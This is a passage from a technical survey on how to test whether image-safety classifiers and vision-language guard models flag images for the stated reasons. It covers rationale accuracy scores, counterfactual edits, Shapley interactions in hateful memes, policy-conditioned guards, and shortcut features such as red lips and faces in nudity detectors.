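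Repeating the image-side test on only the cases where the model's box was accurate barely changed consistency, which went from 79.8 to 79.7 percent for GPT-5.6-luna and from 69.5 to 69.7 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B. An accurate box did not indicate that the verdict would respond when the text inside it changed.

Lee and Choi tested general-purpose VLMs, not dedicated guards, and other models produced most of the labels. But the two tests also suit image moderation. For the kitchen photograph, the policy takes the place of the instruction. If a guard boxes the knife, an investigator can add an exemption for kitchen tools to the policy, or replace the knife with a spoon, and check whether the guard still flags the image. If it still flags the image with the spoon, the verdict depended on something other than the knife. If the spoon removes the flag but the exemption doesn't, the guard may be bad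 at following policies, as many were in PolicyShiftGuard.

### Rationales that don't match the image

A written reason makes claims about the image, so it can contain errors that a box can't. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked the rationales of VLMs classifying harmful memes on four datasets: Harm-C (COVID-19), Harm-P (politics), MAMI (misogyny) and PrideMM (LGBTQ+ topics).

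Their visual evidence score (VES) measures whether the description is accurate. A language model splits the rationale into small factual claims, and a second model checks each one against the image. If e₁ to e_n are the claims in rationale r, and s(e_i, I) is 1 when image I supports the claim and 0 otherwise, then

VES(r, I) = (1/n) · Σ_i s(e_i, I).

Suppose a guard model outputs the sentence "A man in a red hat is pointing a gun at a woman," when the gun is actually pointing at the floor. The sentence contains six claims: a man, a woman, a gun, a hat, the hat's color, and the pointing. Five are true, so the score is 0.83, even though the false claim matters most to a policy on threats. Wang and colleagues found that the models made more mistakes about attributes and relations, such as the pointing here, than about which things were present.

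The safety attribution score (SAS) covers the step from the description to the judgment. It uses only rationales without visual errors and combines the rates of three mistakes:

SAS = 1 − (over-flagging + under-flagging + misattribution) / 3.

Over-flagging means calling a harmless meme harmful and inventing a harm to justify it. Under-flagging means passing a harmful meme and identifying no harm. Misattribution means flagging a harmful meme for the wrong reason, such as naming the wrong target group. With error rates of 30, 10 and 20 percent, the score would be 0.80. In the experiments, over-flagging was generally more common than under-flagging.

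When Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned in plain text, the image supported 73 to 81 percent of its claims, depending on the dataset. The 32-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower on all four datasets. Eight methods that add more elaborate reasoning or let the model crop and zoom did not consistently improve the scores.

Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better reasons. Thyme, a method that trains a model to manipulate the image while it reasons, raised accuracy on Harm-C from 66.4 to 78.9 percent but lowered the visual evidence score from 73.3 to 71.4. On PrideMM, it raised accuracy by 14.4 points and the visual evidence score by 1.8, but the attribution score fell by 7.4, meaning that more of the reasons cited the wrong harm.

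Models often don't zoom in, or they crop to nearly the whole image, so they miss the closer look that might help them before they write. With DyFo, which lets the model decide when to use tools such as zooming, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used one on 21 to 28 percent of memes. It made a crop smaller than 85 percent of the image on only 12 to 15 percent of memes.

### Training for better reasons

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called TCG-RL, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers and learns from a reward for each. The reward covers the output format, the correctness of the verdict and the accuracy of the claims. It also includes a comparison with a rationale that a fixed model wrote for the same meme without any image tools. If F is the visual evidence score of the new rationale and F_ref that of the reference, the model gets

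- a bonus if F − F_ref > ε,
- a penalty if F − F_ref < −ε,
- neither if the difference is smaller than the margin ε.

The aim is to reward zooming only when it makes the description more accurate. Each table cell gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, visual evidence score and safety attribution score, in that order.

| Dataset | Plain text reasoning | Thyme | TCG-RL without the comparison | TCG-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
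| Harm-C | 66.4, 73.3, 80.7 | 78.9, 71.4, 79.9 | 74.8, 81.9, 82.0 | 78.0, 94.5, 82.7 |
| Harm-P | 56.9, 76.4, 76.6 | 65.1, 76.2, 72.0 | 64.5, 88.1, 75.3 | 65.3, 97.0, 76.8 |
| MAMI | 71.4, 81.4, 75.9 | 78.3, 80.7, 70.7 | 78.2, 90.0, 87.4 | 77.3, 97.8, 86.0 |
| PrideMM | 60.2, 75.7, 72.7 | 74.6, 77.5, 65.3 | 71.8, 86.7, 75.0 | 76.8, 95.8, 78.5 |

Training rewarded the same kind of score that the table reports, so the visual evidence scores of 94.5 to 97.8 may overstate how close the problem is to being solved. A model can raise this score by describing the image better, but also by making fewer and safer claims, such as that the meme contains a man. Wang and colleagues report that the new rationales are more concise, which fits the second explanation, but also more relevant to safety, which counts against it without ruling it out. The attribution score, which the comparison leaves out, improved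 much less on Harm-C and Harm-P, by 2.0 and 0.2 points over plain text reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to Thyme's, so the better descriptions at least didn't come with worse verdicts.

### A true reason that isn't the reason

Suppose a guard flags the kitchen photograph and writes, "There is a chef's knife on a cutting board, and the policy forbids visible blades." The rationale describes the image correctly and applies the policy correctly, so it would do well on both measures. But the guard's score depended much more on the stain than on the knife, so the rationale doesn't give the main reason for the flag.

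A language model can write a reason for a flag from the image, the policy and the verdict alone, so a second guard that had never seen the first one's score could write it equally well. The way developers train guards encourages such reasons. SafeVision, for example, learns from questions and answers that another VLM wrote about each image, and those texts can't contain information about how SafeVision reaches its own verdicts. Its training also gives more weight to the words of the verdict than to those of the explanation.

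SafeVision's accuracy suggests that its verdicts don't depend on its explanations. Across six collections of unsafe images, it averaged 89.1 percent whether it output only a label or also wrote an explanation, and the two scores differed by at most about two points on any one collection. The verdicts on some images may still have differed, but if they depended heavily on the explanations, accuracy should have dropped without them.

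For other guards, written reasoning may contribute more. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared label-only guards with one that reasons before its verdict. On harmful text prompts, the better label-only guard scored 78.0 and the reasoning guard scored 78.7. On two sets involving images, the reasoning guard led by 5.4 and 4.1 points. It also had 3 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

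A guard's output format is a poor basis for trusting its reasons, because writing the reason first doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed objects from images and measured how much the answer probabilities of eight open VLMs changed. When removing an object made a large difference, explanations written after the answer mentioned that object more consistently than reasoning written before the answer. This is surprising, because only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer. Perhaps a model that has already answered writes a short justification focused on the most decisive object, while reasoning written in advance covers the whole scene.

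To test an explanation, an investigator has to change what it cites. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) automates this. Its method identifies the visual details that the explanation mentions, uses an image editor to change one at a time, and prompts the model again. A language model then gives two scores of 0 or 1, one for whether the new answer is consistent with the edit and one for whether the new explanation reflects it. The final score is their product.

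In the kitchen photograph, the editor would replace the knife with a spoon. The guard's score would probably fall only slightly, so the picture would still be flagged. The first mark would then be 0, making the product 0 even if the new rationale correctly left out the knife.

Some edits shouldn't change the verdict. If a rationale for the picture of two pistols cites the left one, replacing that pistol still leaves a weapon in view, and a good guard model will still flag the image. A newer paper on the same method, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), therefore doesn't require every edit to change the answer. It counts a change as evidence of dependence only where the edit should have caused one.

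### Grading the explanation

Since editing images takes time, many evaluations have another model grade the explanation instead. GPT-4o gave SafeVision's explanations 8.99 out of 10, its own 8.04, those of the general-purpose InternVL2.5 7.21, and those of the dedicated guard LLaVAGuard 5.66. The ratings also reward conciseness, so a lower score could mean that an explanation was false or just too long. Wang and colleagues' visual evidence score is more informative here because it shows which individual claims failed.

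A grade for each verdict can be more useful than an average for the whole model, because a system can act on it. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, use one to decide when a model's answer is too doubtful to accept. The model under test answers a question about an image and includes the crops it zoomed in on. A smaller model, the selector, reads everything and outputs three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant region, and whether the answer fits the crops. The overall confidence is

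c = 0.6 · c_correct + 0.3 · c_location + 0.1 · c_coherence,

and the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold.

To train the location score, Rodriguez and Rohrbach divide the overlap by the area of the true box alone instead of using IoU, because a crop may include some surroundings as long as it contains the evidence. In the knife example, this gives 90,000 / 120,000 = 0.75, which is exactly their threshold for a successful crop. But a crop of the whole photograph scores 1.00, so the loose crops that Wang and colleagues observed would also pass.

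The tests measure coverage, the share of questions the system can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. On V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, OpenAI's o3 could answer 23.1 percent of the questions with at most 5 percent errors, but none with a selector trained only to predict correctness. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figures were 95.0 and 40.7 percent. On photographs taken by blind people, coverage with o3 was only 11.7 percent at an error limit of 20 percent. The location score accounts for most of the benefit. With the open model whose answers trained the selector, average coverage over five benchmarks was 24.1 percent with correctness alone and 27.0 percent with location added, and using all three scores did not change it further.

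These were ordinary questions about images, so a selector for safety flags would need its own tests. It could suit moderation, where a platform could act on confident flags and send the rest to a human reviewer. It might also catch some false flags. For example, if a guard flagged a harmless kitchen picture as violent and supplied a crop of tomato sauce, a selector that recognized the sauce would give the flag a low score.

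But the selector learns from correct answers and from boxes around the relevant evidence, not from experiments that test what the answer depended on. In the original kitchen photograph, a guard could zoom in on the knife, flag the picture and give the visible blade as its reason. The flag is correct, the crop contains the knife and the reason matches the crop, so all three scores should be high, even if the verdict depended mainly on the stain.

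## Images whose harm lies in no single region

Sometimes the reason for a flag isn't in any one part of the image, although people who use boxes, crops and heatmaps to find it assume that it is. For example, a photograph might show people queuing at a border crossing, with the caption "Time to call pest control." The photograph alone could illustrate a news report, and the caption alone could accompany a picture of ants, but together they compare migrants to vermin.

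Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built a dataset around such cases. They added "benign confounders", harmless memes that make it hard for a classifier to succeed using only the picture or only the words. On this dataset, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of 0.53 for the best model that used only one of these inputs, and 0.80 for a model that used both. The model that used both also generates reasoning before classifying a meme, so the extra input may not account for the whole gap.

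### When both parts are needed

Suppose a classifier gives the border meme a score of 0.05 with neither picture nor caption, 0.10 with either one alone, and 0.90 with both. Whichever part is added first raises the score by 0.05 and the other raises it by 0.80, so each part's Shapley value is the average, 0.425. These values correctly credit the parts equally, but they don't show that either part is almost harmless without the other.

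The missing information is in the interaction term:

I = v(both) − v(picture) − v(caption) + v(neither) = 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05 = +0.75.

A positive value means that the two parts together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The two pistols from earlier have nearly the same Shapley values, 0.45 each, but an interaction of −0.80, because either pistol alone is enough to produce a high score.

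With only two parts, each Shapley value is the part's effect on its own plus half the interaction, which gives 0.05 + 0.375 = 0.425 for the caption and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 for a pistol. A heatmap shows only these totals, so it doesn't reveal whether either part is enough to trigger the flag or both are needed. This matters to someone appealing a flag, who can clear the meme by changing the caption alone but has to cover both pistols to clear the other image.

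Context can also make a symbol acceptable. Suppose a photograph shows a swastika banner, and a museum label next to it lowers the score:

| Image | Neither part | First part only | Second part only | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.425, 0.425 | +0.75 |
| Two pistols | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45, 0.45 | −0.80 |
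| Banner and museum label | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55, −0.30 | −0.60 |

The last two interactions are both negative, but the second pistol repeats existing evidence for the flag, while the label is evidence against it. The label's negative Shapley value distinguishes the two cases, so Shapley values and interactions are worth reporting together. A heatmap that drops negative values would hide the label, just as Grad-CAM hid the medical equipment.

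Interaction terms also depend on whether they are computed from logits or scores. A classifier that adds up evidence might give a logit of −3 when neither part is present, −1 when only one is, and +1 when both are. These logits have no interaction, but the corresponding scores of 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73 give an interaction of +0.24, only because σ is curved. For the border meme, the interaction is strongly positive on both scales.

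### Pairs of patches and words

Real memes have many words and many image patches. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, compute an interaction for every pair of patch i and word j, averaged over what else is visible:

Φ_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where n is the total number of patches and words, and S runs over all sets that contain neither i nor j. Their published formula also divides by 2, which would turn the meme's +0.75 into +0.375, but their sampling method does not. Anyone comparing values between tools needs to check which version each one uses.

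This produces one heatmap per word. A moderator could select "pest" and look for the patches that raise the score in combination with it. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) offers a similar view for CLIP. The full table of interactions is too large to display, so the user picks some words and the software adds up their interactions with each image region.

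The calculation takes a lot of compute because it needs tens of thousands of scores for 49 patches, 14 words and 128 random sets. With Wang and Wang's fairly small models, it took 70 seconds per example on a laptop, or 17.5 seconds with 32 sets. The method also blacks out patches, so it has the usual problems with fillers.

Wang and Wang summarize each table by its synergy ratio, the share of total interaction strength that is positive. The ratio seems much less useful than the table. It ranges only from 0.41 to 0.62 in their ten examples, with right and wrong answers on both sides of 0.5, and random noise centered on zero would also give about 0.5. Individual pairs can be more revealing than the ratio. When a model answered "orange" to a question about the color of a white bottle top, the map showed strong positive interactions with colorful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator.

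Attention between words and image regions can also suggest a link, and it takes less computation to measure. In one example from *MARMOT* (2021), a word in a hateful meme had a high attention weight with the word "cow" in an automatic description of the picture. The same word had almost no such link in a harmless meme with a different picture. In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (2022), Hee, Lee and Chong found links between the word "dishwasher", used as a sexist slur, and regions showing a woman. But they displayed the four attention heads that showed the links best, and a large attention weight may have little effect on the score.

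Even when classifiers do combine text and image, they can rely on combinations that are poor signs of hate. The same classifier flagged a meme about a dishwasher that the dataset labels as non-hateful, and the word "dishwasher" contributed heavily to the flag. Hee and colleagues infer that the classifier had learned to treat that word combined with a picture of a woman as hateful.

### Picture or words?

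Two studies of meme classifiers reached opposite conclusions on the simpler question of whether the picture as a whole or the text contributes more to the score.

Hee and colleagues computed gradients for every input, rescaled them, and added them up separately for words and image regions. Averaged over 500 memes, the totals were 3.0 to 3.2 for text and 4.1 to 7.7 for images across four versions of two models. The researchers concluded that the image contributes more than the text.

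However, the models received 100 image regions per meme and an average of about 14 words. Hee and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on whichever input has more features. The image total may also be larger because a sum over 100 items tends to be larger than a sum over 14. For the model with the highest image total, dividing by the number of items gives roughly 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, which reverses the order. These averages aren't a fair measure either, since one word can be a whole insult and one region may show a patch of sky. The totals therefore don't establish which input the models rely on more.

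The Shapley study by Aggarwal and colleagues, which put the text's share at 83 percent, avoided this problem by cutting the picture into about as many patches as there were words. A meme with 14 words would get 16 patches. The share is

text share = φ(text) / (φ(text) + φ(image)),

where φ adds up the Shapley values of all words or all patches. Positive and negative values can cancel in these sums, so a picture with strong effects in both directions could appear unimportant.

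The two results needn't contradict each other. Aggarwal and colleagues explained only one classifier. It processes the picture and text separately and joins them at the end, while the models in the gradient study mix the two throughout. Gradients and Shapley values also measure different things.

Neither percentage shows whether a classifier combines the picture and the caption. The text share for the border meme is 50 percent, but it would also be 50 percent for a classifier that flagged the meme on either the picture or the caption alone. That classifier would be much worse, because it would also flag the news photograph and the ants.

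A more direct test replaces one part of a meme and keeps the other. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with memes about well-known people. A classifier trained on Kiela and colleagues' dataset had a macro-F1 of 0.75 when the words changed and 0.43 when the person changed. A classifier of the same design, trained on memes about COVID-19 and US elections, scored 0.45 and 0.42 respectively. The imbalance therefore depends on the training data, and one percentage can't describe meme classifiers in general.

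Newer models still have trouble judging an image and a text together. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, tested eleven models on 8,187 image-text pairs, including pairs that are harmful only in combination. According to Promptfoo's *VLSU Plugin*, a tool built on that dataset, models often score above 90 percent when they judge an image or a text alone, but between 20 and 55 percent when they judge both together. About a third of the errors occurred even though the model had classified each part correctly. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, also warn that a model's safety behavior can come from a shortcut in one input instead of the combined meaning of the image and text.

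### Marking who is under attack

One response is to replace the single heatmap with a record that has separate fields. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmTrace*, have a model output a verdict on a meme and, if it is harmful, four more items:

- the category of the target, such as gender or religion
- the specific person or group
- the words that mention the target
- boxes around the target in the picture

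The box field stays empty when the target appears only in the words, and the text field stays empty when it appears only in the picture. This improves on a heatmap, which always has a brightest point. For the border meme, the boxes would surround the people in the queue, and the text field would be empty because the caption never mentions them.

Li and colleagues count a record as correct only if the verdict and every field are right, with some tolerance for wording and box placement. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right verdict on 73.8 percent of memes but produced a correct record for only 17.6 percent of the harmful ones. After training, the figures were 80.2 and 52.5 percent. GPT-5.2 reached 75.9 and 28.3 percent. Only the first figure in each pair includes harmless memes, but the gaps are far too large for that to explain them. A reviewer who trusted the details because the verdicts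 were usually right would often be misled.

The training rewards the verdict and the record separately, and it rewards the record only when the model correctly labels a harmful meme as harmful, so a good box can't make up for a wrong verdict. Training on ordinary examples had already raised the share of correct records to 43.2 percent, so this reward accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

The box score can mislead on memes with several targets because it compares the smallest rectangle around all the predicted boxes with the smallest rectangle around all the true ones. If the targets are two people at opposite edges of the picture, the true rectangle covers nearly the whole image, so a model that boxed the entire image would pass.

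More importantly, the record identifies who is attacked but not how. It would show that the border meme is about migrants, but not that "pest control" makes it hateful. Li and colleagues also don't test whether changing the target changes the verdict.

### The policy as part of the cause

A guard model's policy can change whether an image counts as unsafe, much as a caption can. Piao and colleagues had people label the same images under five policies. The share labeled unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59 percent under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a couple embracing.

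In one example, a museum display contains a revolver, and the policy explicitly allows historical and educational displays of guns. QwenGuard flagged the image anyway, on the grounds that firearms violate the policy. A heatmap centered on the revolver would look convincing and might even be faithful, but no map of the image can show that QwenGuard failed to apply the policy's exception.

Training on a single policy makes this worse. A model fine-tuned on the strictest policy had an F1 of 84 out of 100 under that policy and 19 under the second most permissive one. Fine-tuning on the most permissive policy made the model call everything safe. Piao and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with policy-specific rewards as a remedy, but their best version averaged 49.4 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the general-purpose model it started from. Guards that adapt to a new policy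 mostly don't exist yet.

Editing the policy, as in the earlier test with kitchen tools, would confirm the mistake. If deleting the museum exemption leaves the revolver's score unchanged, the guard model wasn't using the exemption.

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, make the policy's role visible by turning it into a program. Their system, GUARDEN, works like this:

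1. A language model splits a written rule into smaller conditions and joins them with AND, OR and NOT. It stops when each condition concerns either the state of one object or a relation between two objects.
2. For a given image, a VLM lists the objects and relations that the conditions require.
3. An object detector, a text reader and a depth estimator look for the objects, and fixed geometric rules decide the relations.
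4. The program combines the results into a verdict.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an online casino advertisement that features a cartoon mascot. Before 2022, the UK advertising code asked whether an advertisement appealed more to under-18s than to adults. GUARDEN turned that rule into

character skews young OR text skews young OR whole advertisement skews young.

The revised code forbids strong appeal to minors, however much the advertisement also appeals to adults:

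(character OR text OR whole advertisement strongly appeals to minors) AND NOT (advertiser has taken mitigating steps).

The mascot passes the first rule and breaks the second, which matches the real rulings. The pixels are identical in both cases, but the mascot has to meet a different condition, and the program shows which one.

On rules for social media content, GUARDEN had an F1 of 69.0, compared with 59.5 for the best alternative and 26.6 for prompting the same VLM with the full rule. It also handled symbols in context better. On images containing hate symbols, the rate of wrongly reported violations fell from 17.5 percent with direct prompting to 2.3 percent with GUARDEN. Removing the checks on relations between objects caused a 30.1 percent relative drop in F1, more than any other change the team tested, which suggests that relations contribute a lot to the verdicts in these domains.

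The program guarantees that the verdict follows from the conditions, which most written rationales can't guarantee, but not that each condition was judged for the right reason. A neural network still judges conditions such as "strongly appeals to minors", and its judgment could depend on bright colors in the background. GUARDEN checks the whole advertisement to catch risks that emerge only from picture and text together, so in these cases it again can't point to a smaller region. An image also can't usually show whether an advertiser has taken steps to keep it away from children.

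Kim and colleagues add that GUARDEN can't be better than the rule it is given and that it doesn't reason from precedents as a human reviewer might.

### Harm by function

The images in FVH-Bench are dangerous because of what they help someone do, a risk that Zhu and colleagues call functional visual harm. The benchmark covers five functions: helping people carry out harmful actions, fabricating evidence, imitating a digital interface, using the appearance of authority, and presenting harmful content persuasively.

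A forged bank letter is a simple example. Its logo, layout and signature all appear on genuine letters, and its claims might be harmless in a plain text message. Masking the logo may lower a classifier's score, but a policy can't sensibly forbid the logo. The image is a violation because, as a whole, it passes for a genuine letter from the bank.

The dedicated guards caught between 1.6 and 44 percent of such images. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6 percent when given only the image and 43.0 percent when also given the prompt that produced it. Some of the evidence it needed was therefore in the prompt, so an attribution map of the image could not show it.

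Zhu and colleagues then checked conditions one at a time. For each function, a VLM judges whether the image has the relevant content, whether the harm is substantive, and whether the visual form supports it. An image is unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one function and no exception applies. The share of harmful images caught rose from 49.8 percent under a general policy to 80.4 percent with Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 62.6 to 90.8 percent with GPT-5.4. The method needed an average of 1.57 model calls per image.

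These gains are large, but the same researchers defined the functions for both the benchmark and the detector, so the detector checked for the kinds of harm the test contained. It also flagged none of the harmless images, but that doesn't guarantee few false alarms elsewhere, because Shieldstral flagged none of them either and still produced many false alarms on Bluesky.

### What to show when the cause is a relation

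The problem extends to sets of images. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three pictures, one of scattered pills, one of an empty medicine bottle and one of a man lying down. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest a suicide by overdose. OpenAI's moderation service caught 16 percent of such sets when the researchers joined the pictures into one image, and Llama Guard 4 caught less than 6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94 percent but also flagged about a third of the harmless sets.

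Even pairwise interactions can mislead. Suppose the score is 0.85 with all three pictures and 0.05 with any fewer. The averaged formula gives each pair an interaction of +0.40, although no pair raises the score on its own. Someone who saw only the pairwise values might think two pictures were enough to raise it.

Lv and colleagues trained a guard, MiShield, to explain such sets in three sentences. The first names the important things in the pictures, the second describes how they are related, and the third draws the conclusion. MiShield caught 92 percent of the harmful sets and passed 90 percent of the harmless ones. A difference in style may have made the test easier, because Lv and colleagues generated most of the harmful pictures with AI but describe the harmless sets only as collected and then checked by people.

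Leaving the sentence about the relation out of the training examples lowered accuracy only from 91.1 to 90.1 percent, while leaving out the first sentence lowered it to 88.0 percent. The model can probably infer the relation once it has listed the pills, the bottle and the man. The sentence about the relation may still be the most useful one for a moderator, who might otherwise see three harmless pictures and no reason for the flag.

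A good explanation of a relational flag would therefore name the parts, state the relation between them, and cite the rule the combination breaks. Boxes can mark the parts, but they should be linked, because separate boxes suggest separate violations. For the border meme, the display could link the people in the queue to the words "pest control" and cite the rule against comparing people to animals.

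It would also help to report the scores with each part changed on its own. This tells an appellant whether one change is enough, and it checks the relation that the explanation claims. Benign confounders suggest a way to do this without gray boxes or missing words. Let P and C be the original picture and caption, and let P′ and C′ be harmless replacements, such as a picture of ants and the caption "Long wait today." The interaction is then

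s(P, C) − s(P, C′) − s(P′, C) + s(P′, C′).

All four versions are ordinary memes, so the classifier never scores a strange-looking input. The result depends on the replacements, and repeating the test with a second set would show how much. If s(P, C′) is still above the threshold, the classifier is flagging the photograph of migrants regardless of the caption, and the explanation about pest control is wrong.

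## Finding shortcut features in safety classifiers

A faithful map of the kitchen photograph highlights the tomato stain. This explains one flag, but a developer also needs to know whether the classifier responds to red stains in general and which other harmless features trigger flags. Researchers found some known shortcut features by looking at maps, and others by counting wrong flags for different kinds of image, which requires no map.

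### Shortcut, disputed policy or plain error

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure a model's reliance on a shortcut feature with a "spurious score". For a safety classifier with threshold t and a feature c, the score would be

P( s(x + c) ≥ t, given that s(x) < t ),

where x + c is the image x with the feature added. In other words, take images that the classifier passes, add the feature, and count the share that it now flags. If pasting a tomato stain into 1,000 unflagged kitchen photographs gets 900 of them flagged, the score is 0.90. The added feature has to be something the policy allows, since a pasted pistol would also score highly.

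Some flags that look wrong come from a disputed policy rather than a shortcut feature. The classifier responds to what its developer intended, but people disagree about whether that content should be forbidden. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four safety classifiers on the same 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21 percent and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.76 percent, but the rates alone don't show whether Llama Guard 3 was applying a stricter rule or making more mistakes. A policy can also make passed images look like errors. In *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South collected generated images that they considered harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.5 percent of them. However, the classifier scored the images only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, and some participants had objected to stereotypes, which none of those categories covers.

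A classifier can also perform badly without relying on a misleading feature. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) suggests that moderation systems miss some AI-generated violations because their training data was mostly real photographs.

These causes can be hard to distinguish using test scores. When *SingGuard* tested guards on images without any text, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0025 on weapons. *SingGuard* takes this as a sign that guards need more training on images alone. However, the test images came from Open Images, a general photograph collection, and a guard whose policy allows ordinary pictures of guns would get a similar score. To check, people can apply the guard's written policy to the images. Where they agree with each other but not with the guard, the policy isn't in dispute, and an investigator can start changing image features to look for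 a shortcut.

### Red lips and navels

A visualization revealed the fault in Clarifai's early nudity model. After the window experiments produced only blurry maps, Compton turned to a deconvolutional network, which runs an image network's steps in reverse. It keeps one strong activation in a layer and sets the others to zero. Then it undoes the pooling, removes negative values and applies the filters, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The result shows which pattern in the photograph caused the activation.

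Compton used this to see how photographs would have to change to look more like pornography to the network. For a photograph of a clothed woman, the changes included redder lips. Across several photographs, red lips and navels stood out. Clarifai concluded that the safe part of the training data probably contained too few examples of either.

The usual performance metrics did not reveal this, even though the test set contained 428,271 images. The test images had the same gap as the training images, so a model that relied on red lips could still get good precision and recall. A larger test set from the same source would not have helped, because it would have had the same gap.

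But the evidence consists of a few pictures, and the method discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, a known weakness it shares with guided backpropagation, which failed the weight randomization test. Lips also contrast strongly with the skin around them, which might contribute to their standing out. Compton also ran the method on pornography, where it highlighted the expected body parts, but this mainly shows that the pictures are plausible. A stronger test would be to redden the lips in many safe portraits and count the new flags. The visualization was still valuable because it suggested what to test.

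### Wrong flags on images of women

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) used error rates to find a different fault in three other classifiers: a convolutional network, LAION's detector built on CLIP, and the safety checker distributed with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The safety checker compares CLIP's summary of an image with 17 undisclosed concepts. The test images came from two public collections that the researchers treated as free of sexual content, so every flag counted as a false positive. The table shows the share of images that each classifier wrongly flagged.

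| Classifier | Web images: women, men | MSCOCO photographs: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.2%, 0.2% | 0.8%, 0.2% |
| LAION detector | 18.5%, 0.7% | 5.1%, 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 5.5%, 4.1% | 1.2%, 1.2% |

On the web images, the LAION detector flagged women 28 times as often as men. Many of the women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. The same detector wrongly flagged one of 11,685 photographs without people.

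Leu and colleagues then mapped which parts of the images the classifiers responded to, using Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and RISE for the other two. The LAION detector's maps centered on the face in almost every picture. In one, they highlighted a woman's face even though a man beside her was showing much more skin. The Stable Diffusion checker wrongly flagged sausages, bananas and donuts, and its maps highlighted the donut holes. When it flagged people eating, its maps highlighted the food, whereas the convolutional network's maps highlighted the mouth and face.

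The error rates were therefore enough to expose the gender gap, and anyone looking through the wrongly flagged images would have noticed the donuts. The maps added a more specific hypothesis about the cause. This hypothesis is fairly convincing for food, because pictures containing only food were also flagged. It is weaker for faces, because Leu and colleagues chose their examples from the misclassified images, most of which showed women, and a detector that responded to all faces would produce similar maps for these images. A better test would be to replace a woman's face with a man's and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

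The error rates have a similar problem, because photographs of women and men may also differ in clothing, pose and framing. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports, for example, that images of women made up a disproportionate share of what its training data filters removed as sexual. OpenAI writes that this could be because public image collections contain more sexualized images of women or because the filter learned a bias. OpenAI then loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for particularly important kinds of content.

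*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that demographic shortcut features can be diffuse or appear in different places in different images. It describes a method called OSCAR that looks for them across a whole dataset. OSCAR ranks image regions by importance for three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict the demographic attribute, and a reference model with reduced bias. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking follows each of the others. An auditor could use OSCAR to compare a nudity detector with a gender classifier, but it would probably work better on X-rays, where each region usually shows the same body part, than on ordinary photographs.

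### Wrong flags on art

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. They measured error rates and did not map which parts of the images triggered the flags. NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of the works showing women and 5.5 percent of those showing men. Private Detector, from the dating company Bumble, flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent, and OpenNSFW2 flagged 35.0 and 35.7 percent.

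These flags count as false positives because Riccio and colleagues treated all artistic nudity as safe, which is a policy choice. A platform that bans all nudity would consider the same flags correct. The gender gap would remain under that policy, but it would mean that two of the classifiers missed more of the male nudes.

A classifier can also have a low false-positive rate because it is less likely to flag images in general. Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks, but it caught only 72 percent of a set of pornographic images, while the other two caught about 95 percent. Leu and colleagues couldn't check for this because they chose not to collect pornography, both for ethical reasons and because there was no reliable dataset.

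All three classifiers wrongly flagged 11 of 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, a difference that the gender comparison had missed. Riccio and colleagues see this as evidence that some styles are more likely to be censored. Error rates can't show whether the cause is Serebriakova's brushwork, the poses or something else, so maps would be useful here.

### Measuring bias with a biased classifier

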